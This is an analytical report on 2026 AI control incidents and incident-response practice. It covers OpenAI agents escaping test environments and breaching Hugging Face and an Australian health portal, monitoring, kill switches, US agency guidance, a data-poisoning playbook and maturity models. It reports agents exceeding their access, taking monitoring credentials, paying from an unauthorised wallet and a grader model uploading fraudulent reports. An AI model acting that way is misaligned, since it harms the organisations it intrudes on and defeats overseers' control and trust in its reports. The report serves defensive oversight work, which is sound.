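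News reports give different dates for the breach. Most put it in June, including Coker and Kanchwala's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (2026). In *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gives the date as 18 July. The table shows both dates.

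| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the breach | 11 July | June, or 18 July according to the Associated Press |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Delay | 9 days | 72 to 101 days, or 54 days |
| Did the victim already know? | Yes | No |
| First public disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 24 September, by the prime minister |

*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware) cites the Wall Street Journal for a slightly longer delay in the first case, but the difference is too small to matter here.

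The two delays had different consequences. Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help, so the late notice mainly left it unsure who was responsible. The Australian government did not know about the breach, so for almost two months at least, it could not close the portal, check whether anyone else had used the same weakness or look for similar ones elsewhere. The inquiry it announced will therefore also examine why Australia's security agencies failed to notice the breach.

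Albanese objected to both the delay and the form of the notice, an email OpenAI had sent to a department's generic address. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing 12 days later, on 22 September. By the usual definition, time to notify ended when the email arrived. A more useful endpoint might be when someone with authority had enough information to act.

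This kind of failure is easy to prevent. A response plan can list emergency contacts for likely victims and require staff to phone them and confirm that the right person has received the message. A tabletop exercise would probably expose a missing contact in an afternoon. It is harder to prepare for an agent that might reach almost any website, but national cybersecurity agencies can usually pass a warning to the right department.

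The low sensitivity of the data was partly luck. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the breach to an agent climbing a low fence that nobody had asked it to climb. The same behaviour on another government site could have exposed patients' records, and a notice two months later would have been far more damaging. Severity ratings based only on actual harm would miss this risk, which is one reason to record potential harm as well.

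### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in research wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI also extended its monitors to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the monitors cover every use that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. This substantial expense may help explain why coverage was previously partial.

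The changes to incident response address the failure of 27 June. OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its response plan. The procedure sets out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who may stop a run or allow it to resume. The most severe alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If these staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

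Under the rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The rule will cause some unnecessary interruptions, and a company under pressure to finish a training run may be tempted to classify alerts as less severe. An auditor could check for this by counting the severe alerts that led to a pause and those that staff downgraded.

The new arrangements did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also delayed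 GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent and "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

The second escape may mean that OpenAI had not finished its repairs or that the repairs did not work. But the company connected the escape to its cause and stopped training much faster than it had in July. Escalation had improved, although containment had worsened in one respect, since the switch failed.

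OpenAI then changed how it tests containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the isolation around its research and fixed weaknesses before resuming frontier training. Such testing is now continual, and it extends red-teaming to the containment around a model as well as the model itself. Using models as testers suits the problem, since the July agents had found weaknesses that human testers missed. The main limitation is that a future model may be better at escaping than the strongest model available to test the containment.

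日本時事新聞 reports that by 18 November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically.

The 35-second figure measures only the time from the order to the halt, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5 hours and 34 minutes of 19 July. Under OpenAI's targets for severe alerts, a monitor may take 30 minutes to notify staff, who then have 30 minutes to decide. If both steps take the maximum, the halt adds about 1% to that hour. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June because nobody decided to use it.

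A one-hour limit would have stopped the tests on 19 July by about 13:04, before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. This assumes that staff would have classed the alert as severe, although at first they saw only unusual activity by some internal accounts. The automatic stop matters more than the 35 seconds because it removes the human decision in the clearest cases. OpenAI could show that the whole process works by running unannounced drills and publishing the time from an agent's first forbidden action to the halt.

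Outsiders will have more opportunity to check such changes because OpenAI agreed in November to let four organisations assess its work from inside. US agencies have also published guidance on incidents where an agent exceeds its limits.

### How to read 19 published cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. Some developers have published far fewer cases, which could mean that OpenAI's agents misbehave more, that OpenAI looks harder for misbehavior, or that it is more willing to publish what it finds.

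The number of published cases is the product of three quantities:

published cases = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

A company that has 20 incidents, detects 95% of them and discloses all that it detects will publish 19 cases. A company that has 190 incidents, detects 20% of them and discloses half of those will also publish 19, even though it has nearly ten times as many incidents and does not know about most of them.

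The number of published incidents can also rise when a company improves. Suppose a company halves its incidents from 100 to 50, raises its detection rate from 10% to 60%, and publishes everything it finds. The number of published incidents triples, from 10 to 30. A buyer or regulator who treated that increase as a decline in safety would penalize the company for improving and give its competitors a reason to look less carefully for their own incidents.

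The cases are also too different to count together. An entry can cover hundreds of agents attacking another company or a single agent in one test. In one case, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that testers had not given it. In another, a model that graded other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports. OpenAI searched millions of past runs while investigating the Hugging Face incident, so a small rate of misbehaviour could produce many cases. Without the number of runs examined, a count is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave.

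OpenAI's record shows both weak practice and honest reporting. The clearest sign of weakness is the delays. All four cases published in the week of 16 October dated from June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. It discovered the cryptocurrency payment of 26 June in September, at least 67 days later. In another of the four, an agent got around a government website's controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader marked some of the agent's answers wrong and others right, but did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained them.

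As a sign of honesty, OpenAI published several cases that outsiders might never have discovered, including unflattering details of the agents' reasoning. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes the framework that the company introduced on 16 September alongside six reports. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. It applies from development onwards, so OpenAI can no longer leave out a case because it happened in training.

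However, OpenAI adopted the framework under pressure. On 4 September, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by its agents on the dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By then, fifteen US states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI therefore had reasons to publish other cases before somebody else did.

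Existing law left OpenAI some room to stay silent. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of the EU code's categories of serious incident, and that reports under the code go to authorities rather than the public. Voluntary publication is therefore often the only way buyers can learn about near misses and minor incidents, even though the company chooses what to include.

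OpenAI published its latest case within ten days of the incident on 6 October, while the cryptocurrency case took about 16 weeks from event to publication. The faster disclosure is encouraging but easy to overrate, because a list compiled on 16 October could include an October incident only if OpenAI had found it almost at once. An October incident that takes three months to find will not appear until January. Recent detection times will therefore always look short, and June and October can't be compared fairly until investigators have had equally long to search both months.

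An auditor would learn less from the total of 19 than from who found each case, how long notice took and what the cause was. Repeated causes would be the most worrying sign. The agents in the May, July and September incidents all got past limits on their internet access, and by September OpenAI had already investigated the problem, published a plan and begun to carry it out.

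## Ten practices from US agencies and an industry response framework

On 16 October 2026, after a summer in which several developers' agents escaped from tests and hacked real organisations, the NSA, CISA and NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) published advice on what a developer's incident response should contain. The three US agencies wrote their ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, although companies that deploy such agents may also find them useful. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on AI test environments.

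A year earlier, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a broader plan, the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which adapts SP 800-61 to AI and adds roles and written response steps. The framework focuses mainly on attacks on AI systems, while the agencies' practices deal with agents that exceed their limits without an attacker, so an organisation that runs agents probably needs both.

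### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by agents that breach their operator's limits. The definition covers any limit that defines the task or preserves human oversight, including implicit limits, so an operator can't dismiss an event because nobody had written a rule against it. An event counts whether it happens in development, testing or ordinary use, and even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. An agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation.

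The agencies require only "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident for an event to count as a near miss. The OpenAI agent's failed attempt to get around its limits on 8 May would probably qualify.

In its press release about the guidance, NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company using this wording might not count agents secretly exchanging messages in a test environment as an incident until they harmed someone.

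The agencies advise organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, but they leave further work on severity scoring for later. Until there is a common method, two companies' scores are not comparable. A company that scores by the data exposed could rate the Medicare breach as minor, because the agent reached no personal information, while one that scores by the type of system could rate it as serious. The score may also affect how a company responds, since the agencies say some practices may apply only at certain levels of severity.

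### The practices and the evidence for them

A written policy is weak evidence that an organisation follows any of the ten practices. The last column lists other evidence an auditor could ask to see.

| Stage | Practice | Evidence that it is working |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Dated reports of human and AI attacks on the controls, with repairs |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Drill records that include mistakes and completed fixes |
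| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | The share of planted violations that raised an alert, and how quickly |
| Detect | 4. Validated and secure monitors | Failed attempts by test agents to disable or mislead the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence | Reconstruction of a past run from logs the agent could not alter |
| Respond | 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Time from a forbidden action to a complete halt in an unannounced drill |
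| Recover | 7. Stronger, verified containment before restart | A signed restart decision, with results from old and new attacks |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties | Confirmation from someone at the victim who could act on the notice |
| Report | 9. Notice to government | Dated notices, with the date of discovery |
| Report | 10. Public information | Published cases with causes, dates and the number of runs searched |

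**Prepare.** The agencies advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit flaws and configuration errors. An agent should have only the access its task requires. It should reach the network through a monitored gateway, ideally with a list of permitted destinations, and run on single-use infrastructure where possible. Agents should communicate with one another only through intended channels. Developers should look for places where an agent could leave something for later, copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July would have violated at least two of these recommendations.

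Developers should also tell agents a task's scope and limits. This takes almost no effort and gives monitors a clear standard for judging actions, but it will not restrain an agent that ignores instructions.

Both people and AI systems should red-team the controls before use. The agencies say AI should do this only if actions outside the test's scope cannot harm critical systems, and they list AI red-teaming of critical systems as a subject for future work. The condition is hard to meet because tests in a live environment are the most informative, but an escape there would do the most damage. A developer can attack an isolated copy, but the copy may lack a configuration error that exists in the original.

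Organisational readiness includes drills, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and work with independent auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of nonprofits and research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could use established incident response firms. A large developer could reasonably use both, because their skills differ. METR and Redwood explained why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did in July but did not examine the company's response. An incident response firm could reconstruct an intrusion but might misread an agent's reasoning.

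**Detect.** Testers can validate a monitor by planting forbidden actions and counting the alerts. If the monitor catches all 20 planted actions, Kaur's formula for trials without failures gives 95% confidence only that it catches more than about 86% of such actions. To show with the same confidence that it catches more than 95%, it must catch 59 out of 59.

According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other models. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors because of the volume of data. People cannot read everything, but they can check a random sample for anything the monitors missed. The monitors also need protection from the agents they watch. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

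**Respond.** Collecting evidence and shutting down an agent can conflict. An operator who deletes a single-use machine to stop an agent may also delete the only record of what the agent did, so logs need to go to separate storage while the agent is running.

Good evidence also lets operators shut down less of a system. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, proposes judging AI systems by observability (whether people can see what a system is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it). It warns that an operator who cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend an entire system unnecessarily. At a hospital or bank, the suspension could cause more harm than the original fault.

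The agencies recommend a control policy that sets out the intended response to each defined scenario, and infrastructure that enforces the policy automatically. Staff then do not have to debate during an incident whether unauthorised internet access is serious enough to stop a run.

**Recover.** Under Practice 7, developers should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI strengthened its containment in July, but agents found another way out within two days. Because closing known holes is not enough, verification should include new attempts to escape.

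According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. This makes sense for a restart, which can usually wait a day, but a pause is often urgent. It would be sensible to let on-call staff or automated systems stop the agents immediately and have executives decide whether the project continues.

**Report.** NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that incident reporting and information sharing have different purposes. An incident report formally notifies a designated authority of an event that meets certain criteria. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that others can prevent the same problem. A near miss may fall outside every legal reporting duty and still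 be useful to another developer that uses the same testing contractor.

### Who does what, and what to record

The Coalition for Secure AI uses a RACI matrix, a common management tool, to divide the work among four roles. The responsible person does the task, the accountable person answers for it, consulted people give advice, and informed people only receive updates. The coalition offers its matrix as an example for organisations to adapt.

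| Task | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate the cause | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate with outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
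| Write the review | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

Two of these entries could cause trouble if an organisation copied them uncritically. Consulting lawyers before taking a model offline could delay containment at night, so the organisation should agree in advance when staff may act first and consult later. If engineers are only informed of what the company tells outsiders, a notice may leave the victim unsure what happened, as OpenAI's email did with Australian officials, so an engineer should probably check any notice to a victim.

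Google's crisis response slides describe a role similar to the commander's. The person in this role is the central source of information, runs the main communication channels, keeps a live record of the facts and alerts executives. This helps teams within one incident work from the same facts. It would not by itself have connected OpenAI's warnings in May, June and July, because staff treated those as separate problems.

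A playbook is a set of written response steps for one kind of incident. The Coalition for Secure AI wants each playbook to have six parts:

- a description of the incident type
- the alerts and reports that would reveal it
- criteria for severity, and whom to notify
- immediate containment steps
- technical steps for removing the cause and restoring the system
- a communication plan with message templates approved in advance

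The coalition's six sample playbooks all cover attacks, such as prompt injection or planting false records in an agent's memory. None covers an agent that breaks out of a test by itself. A developer would have to write that playbook and could use the agencies' practices as an outline.

The coalition recommends keeping logs of prompts, records from content filters and traces of the tools an agent used. It also calls for inventories of datasets, model files, prompts and software dependencies. An investigator needs the inventories to find out which products contain a compromised model, and the logs to find out what that model did. After an incident, the team should record a timeline, the root causes and the controls that failed. Each follow-up task needs an owner and a deadline, which an auditor can check.

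### Poisoned training data, from alert to recovery

The first playbook in the coalition's library covers data poisoning, in which someone contaminates a model's training data to change its behaviour. In the coalition's example, an attacker adds fake reviews so that a model favours certain products. Suppose an online shop retrains its shopping assistant each month, on the first, using customer reviews. Under the coalition's template and general response steps, the shop might proceed as follows.

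1. **Alert.** On 20 April, a monitor shows that the assistant recommends one brand of kettle in 30% of a standard set of queries, up from 10% in March. The brand may simply have become popular, so an analyst examines the new data. Thousands of nearly identical reviews have come from accounts created since 3 March.
2. **Triage.** The team considers how many customers and products the problem affects and whether it has legal consequences. Biased advice about kettles is a modest problem. The same attack on advice about medicines would be urgent.
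3. **Containment.** The shop returns to the model from 1 March, suspends retraining and blocks the suspicious accounts.
4. **Removal of the cause.** Engineers delete the fake reviews, find out how they passed the shop's checks and close that route. If the attacker stole a password or access key, they replace it.
5. **Recovery.** The shop retrains the model on the cleaned data, then checks its accuracy, fairness and resistance to attack before full release.

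Containment depends on having a clean earlier version of the model and knowing when the poisoning began. The model from 1 April was trained on the fake reviews. If investigators later find more from February, the model from 1 March is suspect too. A shop that keeps only its two latest models would then have no safe version to restore.

To confirm the repair, the team can give the new model the same kind of queries as before. If the true rate is back to 10%, a random sample of 300 queries should produce a rate between about 6.6% and 13.4% in 95% of cases. A result in that range easily rules out 30%, but a model that still slightly favoured the kettle, at 12%, would probably pass too. Measuring the rate to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 queries, so the shop has to decide how much remaining bias matters before it chooses the sample size.

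The team should also run the test on the poisoned model, kept isolated from customers. If the test cannot distinguish the poisoned model from a clean one, a good result for the new model is not evidence that it is clean.

The coalition also describes backdoors, which are harder to detect because they stay hidden until a particular input activates them. For example, a secret phrase might make a model classify harmful content as safe. Ordinary queries would almost never contain the phrase, so passing even 3,500 of them would not show that the assistant has no backdoor. Investigators can look for likely phrases in the poisoned records and test those. Retraining from data that predates the attack is more dependable, as long as they have dated the attack correctly. They should also check that cleaning the data did not remove so many genuine reviews that the assistant became worse at recommending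 other products.

### What rehearsals have tested

CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with private companies on 13 June 2024, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours on an invented incident, practising how they would share information and coordinate a response. A second exercise, held in September at the San Francisco headquarters of the training-data supplier Scale AI, simulated an attack on an AI system in financial services. CISA drew on both exercises to write a playbook for voluntary information sharing, published in January 2025.

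These exercises tested cooperation between organisations after a cyberattack. They were not designed for the control incidents of 2026, in which the developer's own agent was the intruder and the victim did not know whom to call.

In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, presented a shorter exercise, a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An organisation can repeat an exercise this short whenever its staff or systems change.

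The agencies recommend drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. A company that says it "rehearses its AI incident response" should therefore specify which of these it tried on working systems. Discussing an incident can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to stop a model, but not that the stop mechanism is broken, as OpenAI's was in September.

NIST collected wider concerns at a workshop on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. Its findings appeared in November as Internal Report 8621, and the areas for future work indicate what was missing:

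- resources to help model developers prepare for incidents
- better monitoring and collection of evidence
- ways to share information about incidents
- a clearer division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users

The October guidance addresses the first two at least partly. The division of responsibility may be harder to settle. If a customer's agent makes an unauthorised payment, the developer may hold the model's logs, the deployer the record of tool calls, and the user the bank statement. Each may be unable to explain the event from its own records, and each has some reason to blame the others. A contract can specify in advance who keeps which records, who may stop the agent and how quickly each party must help.

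### Do the practices help the victims?

On 3 December, Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices do provide for victims by advising developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, share information publicly, and set up a channel to receive reports and information from affected third parties.

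Developers give this help voluntarily, however, and only after they discover the incident or the victim works out whose agent is responsible. A reporting channel at OpenAI would have been of little use to Hugging Face, which could not yet identify the attacker, or to the Australian government, which had not noticed the breach. Victims in either position have to rely on their own defences, whereas the ten practices are tasks for the organisation that runs the agents.

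The objection is therefore partly right. The agencies had good reason to write for developers, who control the agents and can prevent harm to many victims at once. Victims can also use existing cybersecurity guidance, such as SP 800-61, because an intruding agent exploits many of the same weaknesses as a human attacker. However, they cannot get information that only the developer has from general guidance.

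A useful notice would include the times of the intrusion, the accounts and network addresses the agent used, the files it read or changed, and any credentials it took. It would also name an engineer who can answer questions. The strongest evidence that practice 8 works is that the victim could close the route the agent used the same day. Governments could reduce the dependence on developers by setting up a central contact point that matches unexplained intrusions with developers' reports of missing or misbehaving agents.

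### CISA's advice on faster containment

On 30 November, CISA issued separate advice for potential victims, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It covers software that lets attackers use AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. CISA had by then responded to numerous incidents involving this software at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. These attacks are not control incidents, because the agents are following instructions.

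Attackers who use this software exploit the same flaws with the same methods as before, but faster and against more organisations. CISA therefore recommends the familiar precautions of removing systems from the public internet where possible, installing security updates promptly, using login methods that resist phishing and giving each account the minimum permissions. These precautions would also help against an agent that had escaped from a developer's test.

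Faster attacks change the priorities for incident response. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, observes that these attackers trade stealth for speed. Their intrusions may be easier to notice, but defenders have less time to stop them. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA also urges organisations to authorise responses in advance.

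Authorising staff in advance to disconnect systems can save more time than better technology. Suppose staff take 10 minutes to assess an alert, 50 minutes to find a manager who can approve disconnecting a system, and 5 minutes to disconnect it, for a total containment time of 65 minutes. A tool that disconnects the system twice as fast saves two and a half minutes, while prior permission saves 50. However, staff with this permission will sometimes disconnect a system over a false alarm, so it should specify which systems they may disconnect and for how long.

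The FBI gives similar advice in Countershift, a six-step approach to resilience that its director publicised on 1 December. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens, who praises its emphasis on deciding beforehand who may act and giving them the means to do so. Harry Thomas of Frenos, another security company, gives the example of someone at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and must work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. Besides permission to "isolate affected systems", that person needs a list of systems the utility can safely disconnect, preferably one it has tested.

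Many small operators have nobody monitoring alerts overnight. If the 2 a.m. alert goes unread until 8 a.m., prior permission shortens the time to containment from 7 hours and 5 minutes to 6 hours and 15 minutes. Thomas and Eichenbaum therefore want the federal government to fund regional response teams and round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security doubts that hiring more people can match automated attacks and favours automated containment. A water utility could most safely automate containment for systems such as office email accounts, where a mistaken disconnection cannot interrupt the water supply, and leave decisions about the pumps to people.

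## The Cloud Security Alliance's maturity model

The US agencies' ten practices describe good incident response but provide no way to grade it. A maturity model adds grades. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry group, published its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* on 19 May 2026. The model has five levels for how well an organisation's security programme protects the AI it uses. The alliance wrote it for security leaders whose companies adopted chatbots, coding assistants and agents faster than anyone could review them.

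The level describes the programme and not any single AI system, so the alliance has a separate catalogue of controls and a questionnaire for assessing individual projects.

### Twelve categories and five levels

The model has twelve categories in three domains. Its structure comes from an older model for cloud computing, described in IANS's *Intro to the Cloud Security Maturity Model 2.0* (2025).

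| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance; organisation-wide enforcement; identity and access; security monitoring |
| Structural | Infrastructure; models; applications; data |
| Procedural | Risk and provider assessment; AI-supported development and supply chain; privacy, compliance and audit; incident response |

The levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. At Level 1 an organisation has no AI-specific protections, so there is nothing to measure. At Level 5 its programme is fully automated and improves itself. Each level from 2 to 5 has one to three control objectives per category, for a total of 48 to 144. Each objective briefly states an outcome that an assessor can check. The alliance gives "manual reconciliation across three sources" as an example for Level 2. It would not recommend stopping there, but an organisation that does this has moved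 beyond Level 1.

The incident response category covers playbooks for prompt injection, compromised agents, abuse of models and theft of data through AI, along with information about current threats. These are mostly attacks, and the alliance's summary of the category does not mention agents that exceed their limits without an attacker, as OpenAI's agents did in July. None of the twelve summaries mentions red-teaming, although a red team could test many of the protections they list, such as filters and limits on an agent's tools.

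The objectives, which the alliance provides in a workbook for registered users, were still provisional at release. Mogull (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, explains that the overall structure had received more than 600 public comments, but the public had not yet reviewed the objectives. The alliance decided that organisations needed the model too urgently to wait for that review.

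### What separates adjacent levels

The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, has a similar model with openly published indicators for both red-teaming and incident response. The model, *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), is a self-assessment with 15 questions, each scored from 0 to 5.

| Score | Adversarial testing | Incident response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | "No AI-specific testing" | No AI-specific response; "ownership unclear" |
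| 2 | AI is "in scope for standard pentests, but not deeply tested" | "General incident process applied to AI" |
| 3 | "Basic adversarial emulation", with defences matched to a public catalogue of attacks on AI | "AI-specific IR procedures", logs that link an agent's steps, and a clear division of duties |
| 4 | "Dedicated AI red team program", with automated attacks built into the process for releasing software | Records that explain an agent's decisions; average times to detect and resolve incidents |
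| 5 | "Continuous adversarial validation" and automatic detection of new techniques | "Continuous post-incident learning feeds adaptive defenses" |

In both columns, an organisation moves from 2 to 3 by treating AI as a separate problem, and from 3 to 4 by giving it dedicated staff, automation or measurement. These distinctions are sensible, but no incident response score requires an exercise. An organisation could reach 3 with procedures that nobody has tried, and 4 by averaging the times of the incidents it noticed.

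The testing column has a similar gap, since it doesn't account for how many flaws the red team finds or whether anyone fixes them. A company could run the same weak attacks every day and describe them as continuous validation.

### SIM3, the established scale for response teams

Security teams have graded incident response for much longer than they have worried about AI. ENISA's *Handbook for CSIRTs* (2017), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls the Security Incident Management Maturity Model (SIM3) the common model among response teams. Open CSIRT Foundation (2019), which maintains it, lists 44 parameters: 10 for organisation, 7 for people, 10 for tools and 17 for processes. A team scores each parameter from 0 to 4:

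- **0:** the team has nothing in place or is unaware of the need.
- **1:** people know what to do but have not written it down. It exists only "between the ears".
- **2:** the team has written it down informally.
- **3:** the head of the team has formally approved it.
- **4:** managers above the team regularly have it assessed.

This scale measures how formal a practice is. One parameter, for example, is whether the team has a process for resolving incidents. A team can reach level 3 without using that process, though the regular assessment at level 4 might reveal that it works badly.

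An AI version would need more parameters. Microsoft recommends adding AI-specific kinds of harm to the categories that responders use. It also recommends protecting responders with measures such as staff rotation, scheduled breaks and peer support, because reading a model's harmful output affects people differently from analysing malicious software. Other parameters should cover who can halt an agent, whether the organisation can obtain logs from the model's developer, and whether its red team adds each real incident to later tests.

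An AI version would also need to reassess teams sooner. S-CURE and PRESECURE's *SIM3 Reference Model* (2015) requires certified teams to renew every three years. A team may lose its ability to stop a particular agent at the next change of supplier, even if its general habits last that long.

### Two companies, two rankings

Suppose a bank and a travel company both use AI customer-service agents. The bank has a 60-page AI incident plan, which the head of its response team has approved, but has never held an exercise. The travel company has a two-page plan and has held two exercises. In March, its staff talked through how they would notify customers. In September, they practised on a working copy of the agent. They judged the severity of a simulated failure, halted the agent 22 minutes after the alert and saved its logs.

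The table gives each of five tasks a document score, which uses SIM3's levels, and a performance score, which uses an invented scale. On that scale, 0 means nobody has tried the task, 1 means staff have talked it through, 2 means they have done it on a working system, 3 means they have also measured it, and 4 means they have had good results in repeated, unannounced drills.

| Task | Bank: documents | Bank: performance | Travel company: documents | Travel company: performance |
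|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge severity | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Save the logs | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Notify those affected | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Restore the service | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3.0** | **0.0** | **1.6** | **1.6** |

The bank scores much higher than the other company on documents but much lower on performance. If an assessor combines the two scores, the bank ranks first whenever documents carry more than about 53% of the weight. The ranking therefore depends on the weights the assessor chooses before looking at either company.

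The bank would probably also score higher on the SANS incident response question. Its plan covers AI-specific procedures, so it would score 3 if its logs and division of duties matched the plan. The travel company has no written procedure for its logs and might score 2, even though measuring containment time is closer to what SANS expects at 4.

The performance scores also have limits. The bank's zeros mean that nobody knows whether its plan works, and the plan might be excellent. The travel company may depend on two or three people who remember what to do, and could lose that knowledge if they resign. Its 22 minutes come from a single drill whose date the staff may have known. If drills are independent and resemble real incidents, even two successes in two drills would give 95% confidence only that staff succeed more than about 22% of the time.

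Still, the travel company has better evidence that it can stop its agent today. The bank could get similar evidence in an afternoon, and the travel company could write down its missing procedures about as quickly.

### How many organisations have rehearsed

Most organisations resemble the bank in at least one respect, according to a survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations had run no AI incident response exercises, 30% had not begun to address AI incident response, and 3% had mature, formal runbooks (written response steps) for AI incidents.

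The 71% covers only Europe. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports a sample of more than 1,800 security professionals worldwide, including 494 in Europe, and a worldwide figure of 64%. If everyone answered the question, the figure outside Europe was about 61%.

The 3% and 30% are probably European too. Mascellino also reports that 37% use AI to automate threat detection and response, up eight points in a year. The implied earlier figure of 29% matches the one for European respondents in ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025), whereas the worldwide figure rose from 32% to 41%. If the 3% is European, it represents about 15 people.

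| ISACA's 2026 survey | Europe | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 494 | More than 1,800 |
| Ran no AI-related incident exercises | 71% | 64% |
| Run AI exercises regularly | 5% | 8% |
| Helped develop AI governance policy | 60% | 56% |
| High confidence in detection and response | 39% | 42% |

Hinton's table labels the main result "Conducted no AI-related incident exercises". It is unclear whether a respondent would count an ordinary exercise with one AI-related question in it. Worldwide, 17% said they included AI incidents in broader exercises and 16% planned to start. Together with the 64% and the 8%, these add up to 105%, so the answers overlap, presumably because many organisations that plan to start have not held an exercise yet.

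The respondents are also individuals, not a random sample of organisations. Some may not know what another department has rehearsed, and 48% worldwide either had no AI incident playbook or did not know whether one existed. The figures are reasonable evidence that AI exercises are uncommon, but a poor basis for estimating the exact rate.

Those who do rehearse may be practising for different incidents from the ones OpenAI had. Rehearsing a response to a fraudulent email, for example, does not teach staff how to stop their own agent. Hinton reports that 24% of AI-related exercises covered exposure of sensitive data through AI systems, 23% covered AI-assisted phishing and fraud, and 21% covered misuse of generative AI by employees or other insiders.

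A separate ISACA (2026) poll of more than 3,400 people in audit, governance, security and related work covers that ability more directly. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident. The travel company gets its best score on this halt time.

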